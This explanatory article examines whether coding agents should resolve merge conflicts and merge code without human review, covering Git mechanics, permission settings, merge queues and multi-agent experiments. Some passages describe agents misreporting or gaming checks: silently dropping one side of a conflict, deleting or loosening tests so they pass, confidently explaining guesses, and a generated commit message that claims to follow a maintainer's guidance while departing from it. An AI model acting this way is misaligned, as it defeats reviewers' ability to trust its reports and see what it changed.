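# Should AI agents resolve merge conflicts and merge code without human review?

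## Branches, conflicts, review and the right to merge

Merging adds a change that someone prepared separately to the code that the whole project shares. Most teams do this with Git, a version control system that records successive states of a set of files and who saved them, and a hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab, which keeps the shared copy and enforces rules about who may change it. Traditionally, people write the changes and resolve any conflicts between them, and in many teams a second person reviews the result before it is merged. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, can now do some or all of this work. Whether they should resolve conflicts is a separate question from whether they should decide what gets merged.

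### From a branch to the shared code

A repository is a project's files and their history, and a commit is a saved state of those files. A branch is a named line of commits that starts from an existing commit and grows separately, so a developer can work on it for days without affecting anyone else's work. One branch, usually named main (or master in older projects), holds the version the team treats as current.

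Work reaches main in a fairly fixed order. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists the steps a developer otherwise does by hand: start a branch, write commit messages, push, open and describe a pull request, get a review, make corrections, and repeat. To push is to send commits from one's own copy to the shared server. A pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request) is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Its page shows the line-by-line difference, called the diff, and lets colleagues comment.

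A team can require a pull request to pass continuous integration (CI) checks and receive approvals before it is merged into main. CI checks are tests, builds and scans that a server runs on each proposed change, and an approval is a reviewer's recorded sign-off. Neither blocks a merge until the team makes it a rule by protecting the branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that administrators can require a set number of approving reviews, passing results on certain checks, and approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for particular files. By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators, so several people may be able to bypass a rule that looks absolute on the settings page.

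### The three-way merge and a conflict over one number

The Git manual illustrates merging with a small history. The main branch has commits D, E, F and G. A second branch splits off at E and adds commits A, B and C. To merge the two, Git compares the newest commit on each branch, G and C, with their last common ancestor, E. This ancestor is called the base, and the method is called a three-way merge.

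The base is needed because two versions alone don't show who did what. If a line appears in G and is missing from C, then either main added it or the other branch deleted it, and the right result is opposite in the two cases. A look at E settles the matter. For any region of a file, write *o* for the text in the base, *a* for the text on main and *b* for the text on the other branch. The rule is then:

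- if *a* = *b*, keep that text, since the two sides agree;
- if *a* = *o*, take *b*, since only the other branch changed the region;
- if *b* = *o*, take *a*, since only main changed it;
- if all three differ, report a conflict.

When every region falls under the first three cases, Git records the result as a new commit, H, with both G and C as its parents. (If main had never moved past E, there would be nothing to reconcile, and Git could advance main to C.) In the fourth case, Git writes both versions into the file between markers and stops. Each such block is a conflicting hunk, and one merge may contain several. GitHub's *About merge conflicts* notes that conflicts also arise when one person edits a file that another deletes. GitHub deactivates the merge button on a pull request until someone has resolved all the conflicts.

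The software blog Haacked has an example that fits on one line. A program contains a timeout, the time it waits for an answer before it gives up. The base sets it to 3000. One branch changes it to 5000, the other to 10000. With the base included, the file that Git leaves behind looks roughly like this:

```
<<<<<<< main
requestTimeout = 5000
||||||| base
requestTimeout = 3000
=======
requestTimeout = 10000
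>>>>>>> feature
```

Git's default display omits the middle block, but the diff3 option adds it. This helps a little, because the reader can see that the limit started at 3000 and both developers raised it. If it had started at 8000, one would have raised it and the other lowered it.

But no rule about text can determine which number is right. The larger one is correct if both developers only wanted to stop slow requests from failing. If the developer who wrote 5000 had found that users leave the page after six seconds, 10000 is a mistake. If one developer had file uploads in mind and the other had searches, the program probably needs two settings, and neither branch contains the answer. The developers' reasons may be in a commit message, in a ticket or only in someone's memory, but they can't be worked out from the three numbers. Tests may not help much either, since the program runs with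 any of the values and a test suite will often pass with all of them.

Many conflicts are much easier than this. Haacked also shows two branches that each add a different import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available) at the same spot in a file. Git reports a conflict because the lines overlap, but any programmer can see that both imports belong. Shen et al. (2022) give an even more trivial case, in which two branches reformat the same line differently, for instance when one adds a space and the other deletes one. "Conflict" therefore covers both routine tidying and real disagreement about what a program should do, and people arguing about who should resolve conflicts can go wrong if they think of only one kind. Haacked's own set-up automates the tedious ones and stops for a person at database migrations, which are changes to a database's structure that must run in the right order.

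### Conflicts that Git does not report

A merge can also finish without conflicts and produce a broken program. Suppose a developer renames the function `sendInvoice` to `issueInvoice` on one branch, updates every existing call and runs the tests, which pass. On a second branch from the same base, a colleague adds a page that calls `sendInvoice`. The tests pass there too, because the function still has its old name on that branch.

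Under this rule, Git takes the renamed lines because only one side changed them, and it takes the new page because only the other side has it. No region falls under the fourth case, so Git reports no conflict, but the merged program calls a function that no longer exists. Haacked (2019) describes the same problem with a renamed variable and says that a code-aware merge tool could in theory fix it.

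This is a semantic conflict, in which two changes merge without a reported conflict but together break the program. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) distinguishes static semantic conflicts, where the merged code won't compile, from dynamic ones, where it compiles but behaves wrongly because one change interferes with something the other relies on. In a compiled language, the rename causes a static conflict, and the build fails within minutes. In a language such as Python, which looks up names as it runs, the error appears only when a person or a test opens the new page. For a dynamic conflict, suppose one branch converts a shop's stored prices from euros to cents, while another adds free delivery for orders above 100. Each branch works alone, but the merged code compiles and then gives free delivery on any order over one euro.

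CI checks can catch such failures only if they run on the combined code, which is less automatic than it sounds. GitHub offers two settings for required checks. Under the strict one, the default, a branch must contain the latest main before it can merge, so the tests see both changes together. Under the loose one it need not, which saves builds, and GitHub warns that checks may then fail after the merge. With the loose setting the two invoice branches can both show green ticks, merge an hour apart and leave main broken. (Merge queues, which test each change against the newest main before merging it, are a way to get the strict guarantee without making every author update a branch by hand.)

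Git reported no conflict here, so nobody would ask an agent to resolve one. Even an agent that handled every reported conflict perfectly would leave the invoice page broken, unless a test or someone reading the code caught the problem.

### Four powers over a change

People who discuss agents and merging often treat four powers as one, though platforms can grant each separately. The last column of the table shows how GitHub documents these powers for one product, Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers.

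| Power | What its holder can do | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Change files in a working copy that nobody else uses | Yes, in its own cloud environment |
| Pushing | Send those changes to a branch on the shared server | Yes, to a single branch |
| Approving | Record a sign-off that counts towards the rules | No |
| Merging | Make the change part of main | No |

This agent cannot mark its own draft pull request as ready for review. The person who asked the agent to create a pull request also cannot approve it, which stops developers from writing code through an agent and then approving it as if somebody else had written it.

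Resolving a merge conflict requires only the first two powers. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes the procedure. A user clicks a button on a pull request and submits a ready-made comment. The agent then fixes the conflicts, checks that the build and tests still pass, and pushes. By default, it pushes to the pull request's own branch and then requests the user's review. Main has not changed at this point, and whoever holds the third and fourth powers can still refuse the proposed resolution.

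Pushing to a side branch doesn't change main, but pushing directly to main amounts to merging without a pull request. GitLab's *Protected branches* therefore describes separate settings for who may merge and who may also push directly, and warns that people who can push directly can skip approval rules, including those for code owners. For branches that feed a live product, it recommends that only maintainers merge and that nobody push directly. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* also lists pushing to a protected branch and merging on one without an approving review as separate permissions, and gives the second only to administrators.

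All of this describes settings rather than agents in general, and the other two powers are also available. In May, GitHub (2026) announced Agent Merge, which can address review comments, fix failing checks and merge once the user's conditions hold. Developers choose which of those steps the software may perform, including the final merge, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*. By September, GitHub (2026) was offering a preview of Agent Merge in the code editor VS Code and listed merge conflicts among the things it resolves. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced AI approvals, which are off by default and count towards the required number when enabled.

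Agent Merge is easy to confuse with auto-merge, an older and much simpler feature that GitHub announced in *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021). Someone with permission to merge turns auto-merge on for a pull request that doesn't yet meet the requirements for merging, and GitHub merges it once it does. According to GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request*, those requirements are the reviews and checks required for that repository. Auto-merge makes no judgement of its own. It waits for two people to approve the pull request if the repository requires two approvals, but if only passing tests are required, it will merge code that no one has read. The fact that a team uses auto-merge is therefore almost no evidence of whether anyone reviews its code.

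In one case, letting an agent resolve conflicts can also let it merge unreviewed code. Suppose a reviewer approves a pull request on Monday, a conflict with main appears on Tuesday, and an agent resolves it and pushes. On GitHub, whether Monday's approval still counts depends on an optional setting that dismisses approvals when a later push changes the diff. Another optional setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. If both are off, the old approval can stand and auto-merge can put the agent's unreviewed resolution into main, perhaps without the team ever having decided to allow that.

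### Two questions

With suitable settings, a team can let agents resolve every conflict and still have a person read and merge every change. It can also have developers resolve conflicts by hand but allow small changes to be merged without human review.

Much of the work of resolving merge conflicts is clerical, like the two imports, and an agent can read the history of both branches, write a combined version and run the tests while a developer is still working out what a colleague was trying to do. If someone reviews the pull request afterwards, fixing a bad resolution takes a comment and a second attempt. But an agent given a conflict between 5000 and 10000 can nearly always produce something that compiles and passes the tests, whether or not it had any grounds for the choice. Once the conflict markers are gone, the reviewer sees an ordinary line of code, and the colleague whose change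 was dropped may never hear about it.

One argument for merging without human review is that agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and a reviewer who approves a thousand lines in ten seconds has not checked them. For a small change with good tests, it may be quicker and no riskier to merge immediately and revert (undo the change with a later one) if something breaks. However, tests catch mainly the failures that somebody foresaw, and when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. A human reviewer can also ask whether the change should exist at all. Some mistakes must be caught before the merge, because a revert does not restore deleted records or undo a data leak.

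## Keeping parallel changes from colliding

If the two developers who changed the timeout in the earlier example had known about each other's work, one of them could have taken on all the timeout changes, or the second could have waited until the first had merged and then seen 5000 already in place. Either way, nobody would have had to guess between 5000 and 10000. Avoidance means dividing and ordering the work so that two finished changes with competing intentions don't meet. Resolution starts later, when both changes exist and someone has to work out what each developer wanted. Most avoidance techniques are older than coding agents, but teams that run dozens of agents depend on them much more, because the number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of changes.

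### How quickly collisions add up

If *n* changes are open at the same time, they form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs. Suppose any pair collides with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one collision is then

```
1 − (1 − p)^(n(n−1)/2)
```

With *p* at 1%, that gives about 10% for 5 changes (10 pairs), 36% for 10 changes (45 pairs) and 99% for 30 changes (435 pairs).

The 1% is only illustrative, and collisions aren't independent in practice, because many changes touch the same few files, such as a central configuration file or the list of a website's pages. If change A collides with B and B collides with C, then A and C have probably touched the same file too. For a given *p*, this clustering makes a day with no collisions more likely than the formula implies, but it also means more collisions on the days that have any. The average number of colliding pairs, *p* × *n*(*n*−1)/2,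 is the same whether or not collisions are independent, and for 30 changes it is a little over four.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured *p* by using Git to merge pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time in the same open-source repository. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of 601 pairs written by the same agent product and 41.7% of 115 pairs written by two different products. With *p* at 19.8%, the formula gives a 48% chance of a collision among three changes and 89% among five.

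That is probably too pessimistic a forecast for a well-run team. The data cover December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were weaker and few teams had much practice coordinating them. Each repository contributed one pair, although ten busy repositories account for 91.4% of all pairs, so the figure describes a typical repository and is a poor guide to the places where agents work most. Some people also give an agent the same task several times and keep the best attempt, and those attempts would naturally conflict. The types of conflict are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. In 15.1% of the reported conflicts, both changes created the same file with different contents, and in another 26.8% one change edited a file that the other deleted. The higher rate for mixed products may also be due to the 122 repositories that used several of them, rather than to the agents themselves.

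Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) report a larger and more often quoted number in *AgenticFlict*, but it measures something else. They simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their target branches and found conflicts in 27.67%. They excluded every merged pull request because Git doesn't record conflicts that a developer fixed along the way. Their sample therefore leans towards abandoned work, some of which had probably sat open while main changed. The rate ran from about 15% for GitHub's Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex, but the comparison doesn't control for differences in how people use these products.

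Neither study has a human control group. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier research in which nearly 20% of merges in 2,731 Java projects needed manual work, but a rate for merges isn't directly comparable to one for unmerged pull requests. We therefore have decent evidence that agents' changes collide often, but no good evidence that they collide more than people's changes would at the same pace.

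### Separate copies

The simplest precaution is to give each agent its own working copy. This can be a clone, which is a full copy of the repository, or a Git worktree, which is an extra folder with its own branch that shares the repository's stored history. Without separate copies, one agent may run the tests while another is halfway through an edit, then spend time debugging an error it didn't cause.

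But separate copies only postpone conflicts until an agent finishes its task and merges its work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. Each agent worked in a separate container with its own clone of the code. When it finished a task, it pulled in the other agents' changes, merged them and pushed the result. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were still frequent.

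### Dividing the work

Carlini had each agent claim a task by writing a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder so that no two agents would work on the same one. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. Course slides from UT Austin describe the general method as any form of file isolation plus any atomic claim, meaning one where exactly one of two simultaneous attempts succeeds. In the course itself, agents claim a task by creating a directory and use worktrees to isolate their files.

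Claiming a task doesn't reserve any files, though, and two different tasks may need the same one. In a stricter scheme, an agent reserves files by listing the paths it intends to edit, and other agents don't edit them until it has finished. But an agent often learns which files it needs only once it is well into the work, and if it crashes, its reservation keeps other agents from editing those files until it expires.

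Carlini's project also shows that the benefit of running agents in parallel depends on whether the work can be divided. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was instead one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so running 16 was no better than running one. Carlini then changed the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files, although pairs of files that failed only in combination needed further work. Better communication between the agents wouldn't have solved the problem, because they had only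 one piece of work to share until Carlini changed the test.

### What locks and a central integrator did at Cursor

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has reported on bigger experiments of its own. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), its engineer Wilson Lin described agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before updating. The agents held locks too long, failed to release them or wrote to the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got through about as much as two or three, because most of them were waiting.

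This is evidence against one lock that everybody needs, and it tells us less about reservations in general. Carlini's agents created a separate claim for each task, so an agent that wanted task A had no reason to wait for one that held task B. (Carlini gives no throughput figures, so the two designs can't be compared directly.)

Cursor next let agents read the shared file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid hard tasks and make small, safe edits. Cursor got better results from a hierarchy in which planners split the goal into tasks and workers carried them out without talking to one another.

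Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers sending their changes through it, the integrator became a bottleneck, and the team removed it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system later peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. When the team required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stall everything while many agents tried to fix it. The team therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested using a separate branch to fix them before a release. The project was an experimental web browser that Cursor didn't intend for outside use. A team whose main branch feeds a live product would find this tradeoff much less attractive.

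In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July Cursor had changed its position. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, also by Lin, says workers handle conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. The new system gives conflicts to a neutral agent, but most of the redesign is meant to prevent them. Planners must make sure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. When a file grows so large that the agents all keep editing it, a worker can flag it, and the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

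Lin compared the old and new systems on the same job, rebuilding the database SQLite from its manual. With the same model, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, a single file collected 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents, which is far from independent pairs. In the new run, the file with the most conflicts had 47.

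The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the old run also made about 70 times as many commits in the same time. Many of those commits were probably agents undoing each other's work. Conflicts per commit fell from roughly one to perhaps half, if the new run kept up its early pace. Cursor also changed many things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from dividing the work better.

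### Small changes and stacks

Dividing work reduces *p*, and merging sooner reduces *n*. The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of *n*, so going from ten open changes to five cuts the pairs from 45 to 10. Waiting for a reviewer keeps changes open longer. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and the change then waits two days for approval, it can conflict with anything that merges in those two days. Human review adds this risk even when the reviewer finds nothing.

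Small changes also touch fewer lines that others might want to edit. Ogenrwot and Businge found conflicts in about 9.9% of pull requests in a group with a median of 2 changed lines, and in nearly 30% in a group with a median of 25. The rate levelled off at 32–33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines. If size causes the difference, cutting a 200-line change to 50 lines barely lowers the individual pull request's risk of conflict, and only very small changes have a much lower risk. But the study shows a correlation, and a two-line correction probably differs from a 50-line feature in more ways than length.

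Some work can't be made small or independent because one part builds on another. Stacked pull requests handle this by starting the second pull request from the branch of the first instead of from main, the third from the second, and so on. Each author (or agent) then already has the earlier changes, and a reviewer sees only what each layer adds. However, a correction to the bottom layer has to be carried up through every layer above it, and if a reviewer rejects the bottom layer, the rest may need rewriting. Stacking suits one agent building a feature in five steps, but it doesn't help much with 30 agents on unrelated tasks unless they work one after another.

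### What a merge queue does

Even well-separated changes can break main together if their tests ran only on separate branches, as with the two invoice changes earlier. A basic merge queue closes that gap in four steps:

1. An approved change joins the end of the queue.
2. When it reaches the front, the queue builds a temporary branch from the newest main plus this change.
3. The CI checks run on that branch.
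4. If they pass, main advances to exactly the state that the checks covered. If they fail, or if Git reports a conflict, the change leaves the queue and its author has to deal with it.

Testing changes one at a time, with a 30-minute test run for each, allows at most 48 merges a day. Teams hit that limit before agents existed. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Uber built its own system, SubmitQueue, because it had many commits that each needed long tests.

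A merge queue can get past this ceiling by testing changes speculatively. Suppose A, B and C are waiting. The queue tests main+A, main+A+B and main+A+B+C at the same time, assuming the changes ahead will pass. If all three runs succeed, all three changes merge after about 30 minutes instead of 90. If B fails, A still merges, but C's run included B, so the queue has to discard it and test main+A+C. More runs are wasted as the queue speculates further ahead. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, the tenth in line gets a usable first run only when the nine ahead of it all pass, which happens about 63% of the time.

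Another way is batching, where several changes share one run. tianpan.co's *The merge queue is the new bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of five pull requests that share one 30-minute run instead of taking two and a half hours one by one. When a batch fails, the queue can bisect it, testing half of the batch at a time until it finds the change that caused the failure. At the same 5% failure rate, a batch of five passes about 77% of the time and a batch of twenty only 36%. Flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code, make this worse, because the queue may bisect a batch that contains no faulty change.

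A more selective method skips the tests that a change can't affect. Valentin Reis, in *Merge, Don't Queue*, describes a system at Base Power, a home-battery company with about 100 employees, where some engineers submit more than 200 pull requests a week with agents. Its build tool computes each change's footprint, the parts of the program that the change can affect. If a change touches only billing, and everything merged or under test since its base touches only firmware and search, the earlier test result still holds and the change can merge at once. Changes with overlapping footprints go through a speculative queue. Reis reports that 40% of merges skip the second test run and that the median time to reach main fell roughly tenfold. These are the company's own figures, and the method depends on the build tool's map of the program, which may miss dependencies such as those between two services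 that read the same database table.

### Do agents break the merge queue?

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, argued on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast in February 2026 that merge queues work for people up to a certain scale. With ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many changes, he said, "it gets completely untenable", because by the time a developer has pulled the newest main and tried to push, main has changed again.

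In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Julien Danjou replied that Hashimoto was half right. Danjou discloses that he runs Mergify, which sells merge queues. He grants that a queue that takes one change at a time will fail under agents, but he blames the number of changes competing for one branch, a problem that would remain without the queue. He thinks main is the only place left where a team can decide what its shared code should be, so he wants to make that step faster through speculation, batching and bisection. He also points out that the hundredfold and thousandfold increases are hypothetical, and that Hashimoto advises a company working on this problem.

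A weakness in Danjou's argument, which he largely concedes, is that these techniques take a lot of computing time, and most teams don't have Google's budget for it. He later discussed a case where this mattered in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*. Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, was running about forty agents on an online game, with about 175 commits a day (up to 250) and a half-hour build. He tried batches of ten with bisection, but the queue grew to 166. He then stopped testing before merging, put 120 to 150 commits on main at once, and had agents fix whatever broke.

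Rough arithmetic suggests how both men can be right. Suppose one build runs at a time. If every batch of ten passes, 48 builds a day can merge 480 changes, far more than Yegge's agents wrote. If every batch contains one bad change, the queue needs three or four more runs to find it and another to test the remaining nine together, so capacity drops to around 80 changes a day. Whether a queue keeps up therefore depends at least as much on how often the agents' changes fail and how many builds the team can afford as on the number of agents.

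Danjou's main objection to Yegge's method is that it makes repairs difficult. Before the merge, every failure belongs to an agent that has information about what its change was meant to do. Afterwards, a new agent has to untangle 150 changes made by agents that have finished. Smith (2026) built a small merge queue that runs on the developer's own machine for much the same reason, so that a failed merge can go back to the responsible agent while the relevant material is still in its context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). Danjou would like large shared queues to do this too, and admits that Mergify doesn't offer it yet. He also accepts that a broken main branch does Yegge little harm, since Yegge is the only person working on that code, but it would be an outage if a second team relied on the same branch.

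### What avoidance costs, and what it misses

These measures have drawbacks. A merge queue is a single point of failure. mabl's *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026) reports that the company has lost a day at a time when its queue breaks, because agents can still write code but nobody can ship it. Test capacity can also run out. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* recounts how the maintainers of the Effect programming library received 207 agent-written pull requests in three days and used up their quota of GitHub test machines.

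Strict boundaries can discourage necessary changes. Lin found that agents were reluctant to touch core code even when it needed changing, and Cursor eventually had to give them explicit permission to break things outside their own area, with a comment explaining why. Boundaries can also hide duplicated work. In the old SQLite run, planners that didn't know about each other produced three separate SQL packages. Git reported no conflict because the packages were in different files.

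Faster queues don't address this part of Hashimoto's worry. *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. AI Agents Need More* (Danjou, 2026), a version of Danjou's reply for Mergify's site, also quotes Hashimoto on the difficulty of getting "any semblance of cohesiveness" onto main. Danjou agrees that ten changes can each pass their tests, pass again as a batch and still make a mess together. Semantic conflicts get through in the same way whenever no test covers the behaviour that broke.

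Some changes also overlap however carefully someone divides the work. Renaming a function that the whole program uses will touch many agents' files, and at Base Power a change to the basic build tools delays everything else. A queue can't settle a real disagreement like the one over the timeout either, because it merges whichever change arrives first and returns the other to its author.

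## How a tool or an agent resolves a conflict

When a merge queue returns a conflicting change to its author, a person, tool or agent has to write a version that combines both sides. Some older tools can do part of this without AI by applying fixed rules, and they leave the conflict in place when no rule applies. A coding agent can also use information that those rules ignore, such as commit messages and other files.

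### Replaying an earlier resolution

Git can record how a developer resolved a conflict and repeat the resolution when the same conflict returns. This feature, called rerere (short for "reuse recorded resolution"), is off by default and helps mainly with long-lived branches. For example, a developer may merge main into such a branch every week to check that the two are still compatible, discard the merge, and meet the same conflict a week later.

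Suppose the two timeouts from the earlier example conflict in a test merge, and the developer settles on 10000. Git saves both the file with its conflict markers and the resolved file, according to its reference page. When the conflict comes back, Git runs a three-way merge with the old conflicted file as the base and the resolved file and the new conflicted file as the two sides. Only the resolved file differs from the base at that spot, so the usual rule picks 10000. Git writes this value into the working file but leaves the developer to do the final check and mark the file as ready to commit.

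Rerere reuses a resolution without checking whether it is good. If the developer chose 10000 in a hurry, Git will reapply that choice until someone deletes the recorded resolution or it expires, by default after 60 days. Git will also reapply it when the reason for it has disappeared, for instance because a colleague has given file uploads their own timeout in another file.

### Comparing syntax trees

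Mergiraf, an open-source merge tool, can settle some conflicts that nobody has resolved before. It parses each version of a file into a syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of the code: a file contains functions, a function contains parameters and statements, and so on. Git asks which lines changed, while Mergiraf can ask which elements changed. Mergiraf's documentation gives this example in the language C:

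```
base:    void notify_attendees(int status_code);
left:    void notify_attendees(long status_code);
right:   int notify_attendees(int status_code);
merged:  int notify_attendees(long status_code);
```

Git reports a conflict because both sides edited the same line. In the syntax tree, the left side changed only the parameter's type and the right side only the result's type, so the ordinary three-way rule works on each element separately. That rule requires the base version. If a developer runs Mergiraf after Git has stopped, it reconstructs all three versions from the conflict markers, so according to its documentation users should turn on the diff3 display, which includes the base.

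Mergiraf also has a list, for each language, of places where order doesn't matter. If two branches each add a different field to the same Java class, it keeps both. If they each add a different statement at the same point in a loop, it leaves the conflict unresolved, because the order of the statements can change what the program does. It can also report a conflict that Git misses. When two branches add the same key with different values to different parts of a JSON settings file, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the key appears twice. Mergiraf puts conflict markers around the two values.

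But it can't choose between 5000 and 10000, two new values for a single element. It doesn't help with the renamed invoice function either. Except in cases like the duplicate key, Mergiraf accepts Git's line-based merge whenever Git reports no conflict.

Changes to separate parts of the syntax tree can still produce incorrect code when combined. Suppose a shop counts orders in whole euros and gives free delivery when `total > 100`. Two developers notice that an order of exactly 100 should qualify. One changes the condition to `total >= 100`, the other to `total > 99`, and both are right. A merge that takes the operator from the first change and the number from the second gives `total >= 99`, so an order of 99 now gets free delivery too. According to Mergiraf's documentation, syntax-aware tools can treat conflicts as resolved when they aren't. Mergiraf therefore prints a command for reviewing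 its work when it has resolved every conflict in a file.

### An agent takes a conflict apart

Agents can look outside the file. Products differ in the details, but the work generally goes like this:

1. The agent fetches both branches, finds their base and tries the merge in a separate copy.
2. It looks for the reason behind each change. The command `git log --merge` lists the commits on either side that touched the conflicting files. The agent can also read pull request descriptions, tests and the code that uses the affected lines.
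3. It writes a combined version.
4. It checks that no conflict markers remain, then runs the build and the tests.
5. It commits the result with both branches as parents and pushes it.
6. It explains what it chose and why.

For the timeout, suppose the developer on main wrote in the commit message that users leave after six seconds, and the developer on the other branch wrote about slow file uploads. The agent could keep 5000 for ordinary requests, add a second setting of 10000 for uploads, and change the upload code to use it. The two developers would probably have agreed on this resolution, but neither rerere nor Mergiraf could have found it, because it depends on the commit messages and on code outside the hunk. If the messages are instead "update config" and "fix timeout", the agent may have no more useful information than Mergiraf does. It should then ask, but it can just as easily guess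 and explain the guess confidently.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, documents nearly the same procedure for its own agent. The agent can edit code outside the conflicting hunks if the resolution requires it, and it abandons the attempt if someone pushes to the branch while it is working. For the fourth step, CodeRabbit lists the project's build and lint commands (a linter looks for suspicious code without running the program) but not the tests. Copilot runs the tests too, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to resolve merge conflicts on pull requests*. The difference matters less in a repository where CI runs the full tests after every push.

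The programmer Simon Willison reports very good results in *Changes to Using Git with coding agents* (2026). He often gives an agent the prompt "Sort out this git mess for me", and he writes that agents can work through the most tangled conflicts by reasoning about what the new code is for and, if the project has automated tests, can make sure they pass before completing the merge. He uses these tools constantly, but he gives no count of successes and failures, so his account doesn't show how often an agent is right. Much of what he describes is trouble with Git itself, such as a failed attempt to copy a commit from one branch to another, and an agent that knows Git's commands well can save a lot of time on such problems. The developer is also at the keyboard and can check the result before anyone else receives it, which isn't true when an agent works through a hundred pull requests overnight.

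### How it goes wrong

The simplest error is to keep one side and drop the other, as Lin found Cursor's workers doing. The result usually compiles, and the standard views of a change can hide the loss. For a merge commit, Git's `show` command by default omits any block where the result matches one of the two sides, so it doesn't show a conflict that the agent settled by discarding one side. The pull request page can also hide the loss, because once the agent has merged main into the branch, the page compares the branch with that newer main. If the agent kept main's 5000, the timeout line disappears from the diff because the branch no longer changes it. If it kept 10000, the diff shows 5000 becoming 10000, which looks like any other edit.

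Tests sometimes expose a dropped change. For example, a branch might fix a bug in one file and add a test for the fix in another, with a conflict only in the first file. If an agent discards the fix, the test still merges, and it fails. But an agent instructed to make the tests pass can loosen or delete that test, and then nothing in the merged code shows that the bug was ever fixed. It would help if CI flagged every resolution that edits a test file in which Git reported no conflict. Some of these edits will be legitimate, such as updating tests after a function is renamed, but there are few enough for a person to review.

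An agent can also invent a compromise that suits nobody. If it sets the timeout to 7500 milliseconds, uploads that need ten seconds still fail, and users who leave after six seconds still leave. The number looks reasonable only because it lies between the two developers' values. On a larger scale, an agent can add a layer of settings that keeps both behaviours when one developer meant to remove one of them.

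### LLMinus and the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has an unusually good record of how people resolved past conflicts, and Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, has tried to use it. In *[RFC 0/5] LLMinus*, a proposal from December 2025, Levin recalls that Linus Torvalds, who merges other maintainers' work into the main kernel, said he could do merges in C "in his sleep" but found them harder in Rust, which he knows less well. After resolving a Rust conflict, Torvalds compares his version with the one in linux-next, a tree that combines upcoming kernel work for testing, and tries to learn from any difference.

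LLMinus extracts old conflict resolutions from the kernel's history and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program search for similar text. For a new conflict, it finds the most similar old ones and gives them to a language model, along with the new conflict and any instructions from the maintainer who submitted the work. This resembles rerere, except that the old conflict only has to be similar and a model adapts its resolution. The first version keeps only files whose final version differs from both sides, so it leaves out cases where the maintainer took one side's file whole. The examples may therefore bias the model towards combining changes when it should choose between them.

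Levin demonstrates the tool on a set of changes for RISC-V, a processor design. In one file, both branches had given the same identification numbers to different processor features. The submitting maintainer had explained that the numbers only needed to be unique and below 128, which removed nearly all the difficulty, and the model kept all the features and renumbered some of them. Levin points out that in the second file the model departed from the maintainer's suggested code. The commit message it generated nevertheless describes the resolution as "following the maintainer's guidance" and, a few lines later, as cleaner than the maintainer's own version. It may well be cleaner, but a busy reader who saw only the first description would have no reason to check for a difference. The message also lists testing that somebody should still do.

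Levin presents LLMinus as support for maintainers' decisions. He plans to compare every resolution it suggests with Torvalds's own and to keep statistics, which would be a much better test than a few demonstrations. He also let the tool resolve conflicts in a set of experimental branches, each combining the work on one part of the kernel.

The replies from Mark Brown (2025), who works on linux-next, were mostly about those branches. He wanted to see demand for more intermediate merges before anyone produced them, and suggested that Levin pick out specific cases where the model did something interesting, since they would otherwise be hard to find. He later added that test-building the result, rather than merging, is usually the main burden of putting more work into linux-next. He neither endorsed nor rejected using a model for conflicts, but if he is right about test-building, faster resolutions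 would save linux-next less than one might expect. The second version, which Levin posted in January (*LLMinus*, 2026), runs a build when Git reports no conflict and asks the model to repair any compile errors. That could catch the invoice rename in a compiled language, though not the free delivery error. By then Levin was testing the tool on about 40 branches, but he didn't intend this to replace anyone's existing process.

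### What different products permit

The most cautious design only reports conflicts. Rust Forge's *Merge Conflicts* describes a bot used by the Rust programming language project that detects when a pull request has come into conflict and posts a comment asking the author to fix it. At the other extreme, *Merge review*, the documentation of a system that assigns tasks to agents, describes a "merge steward" agent that resolves the conflicts, reviews the code, runs any tests the project has configured, and merges to main.

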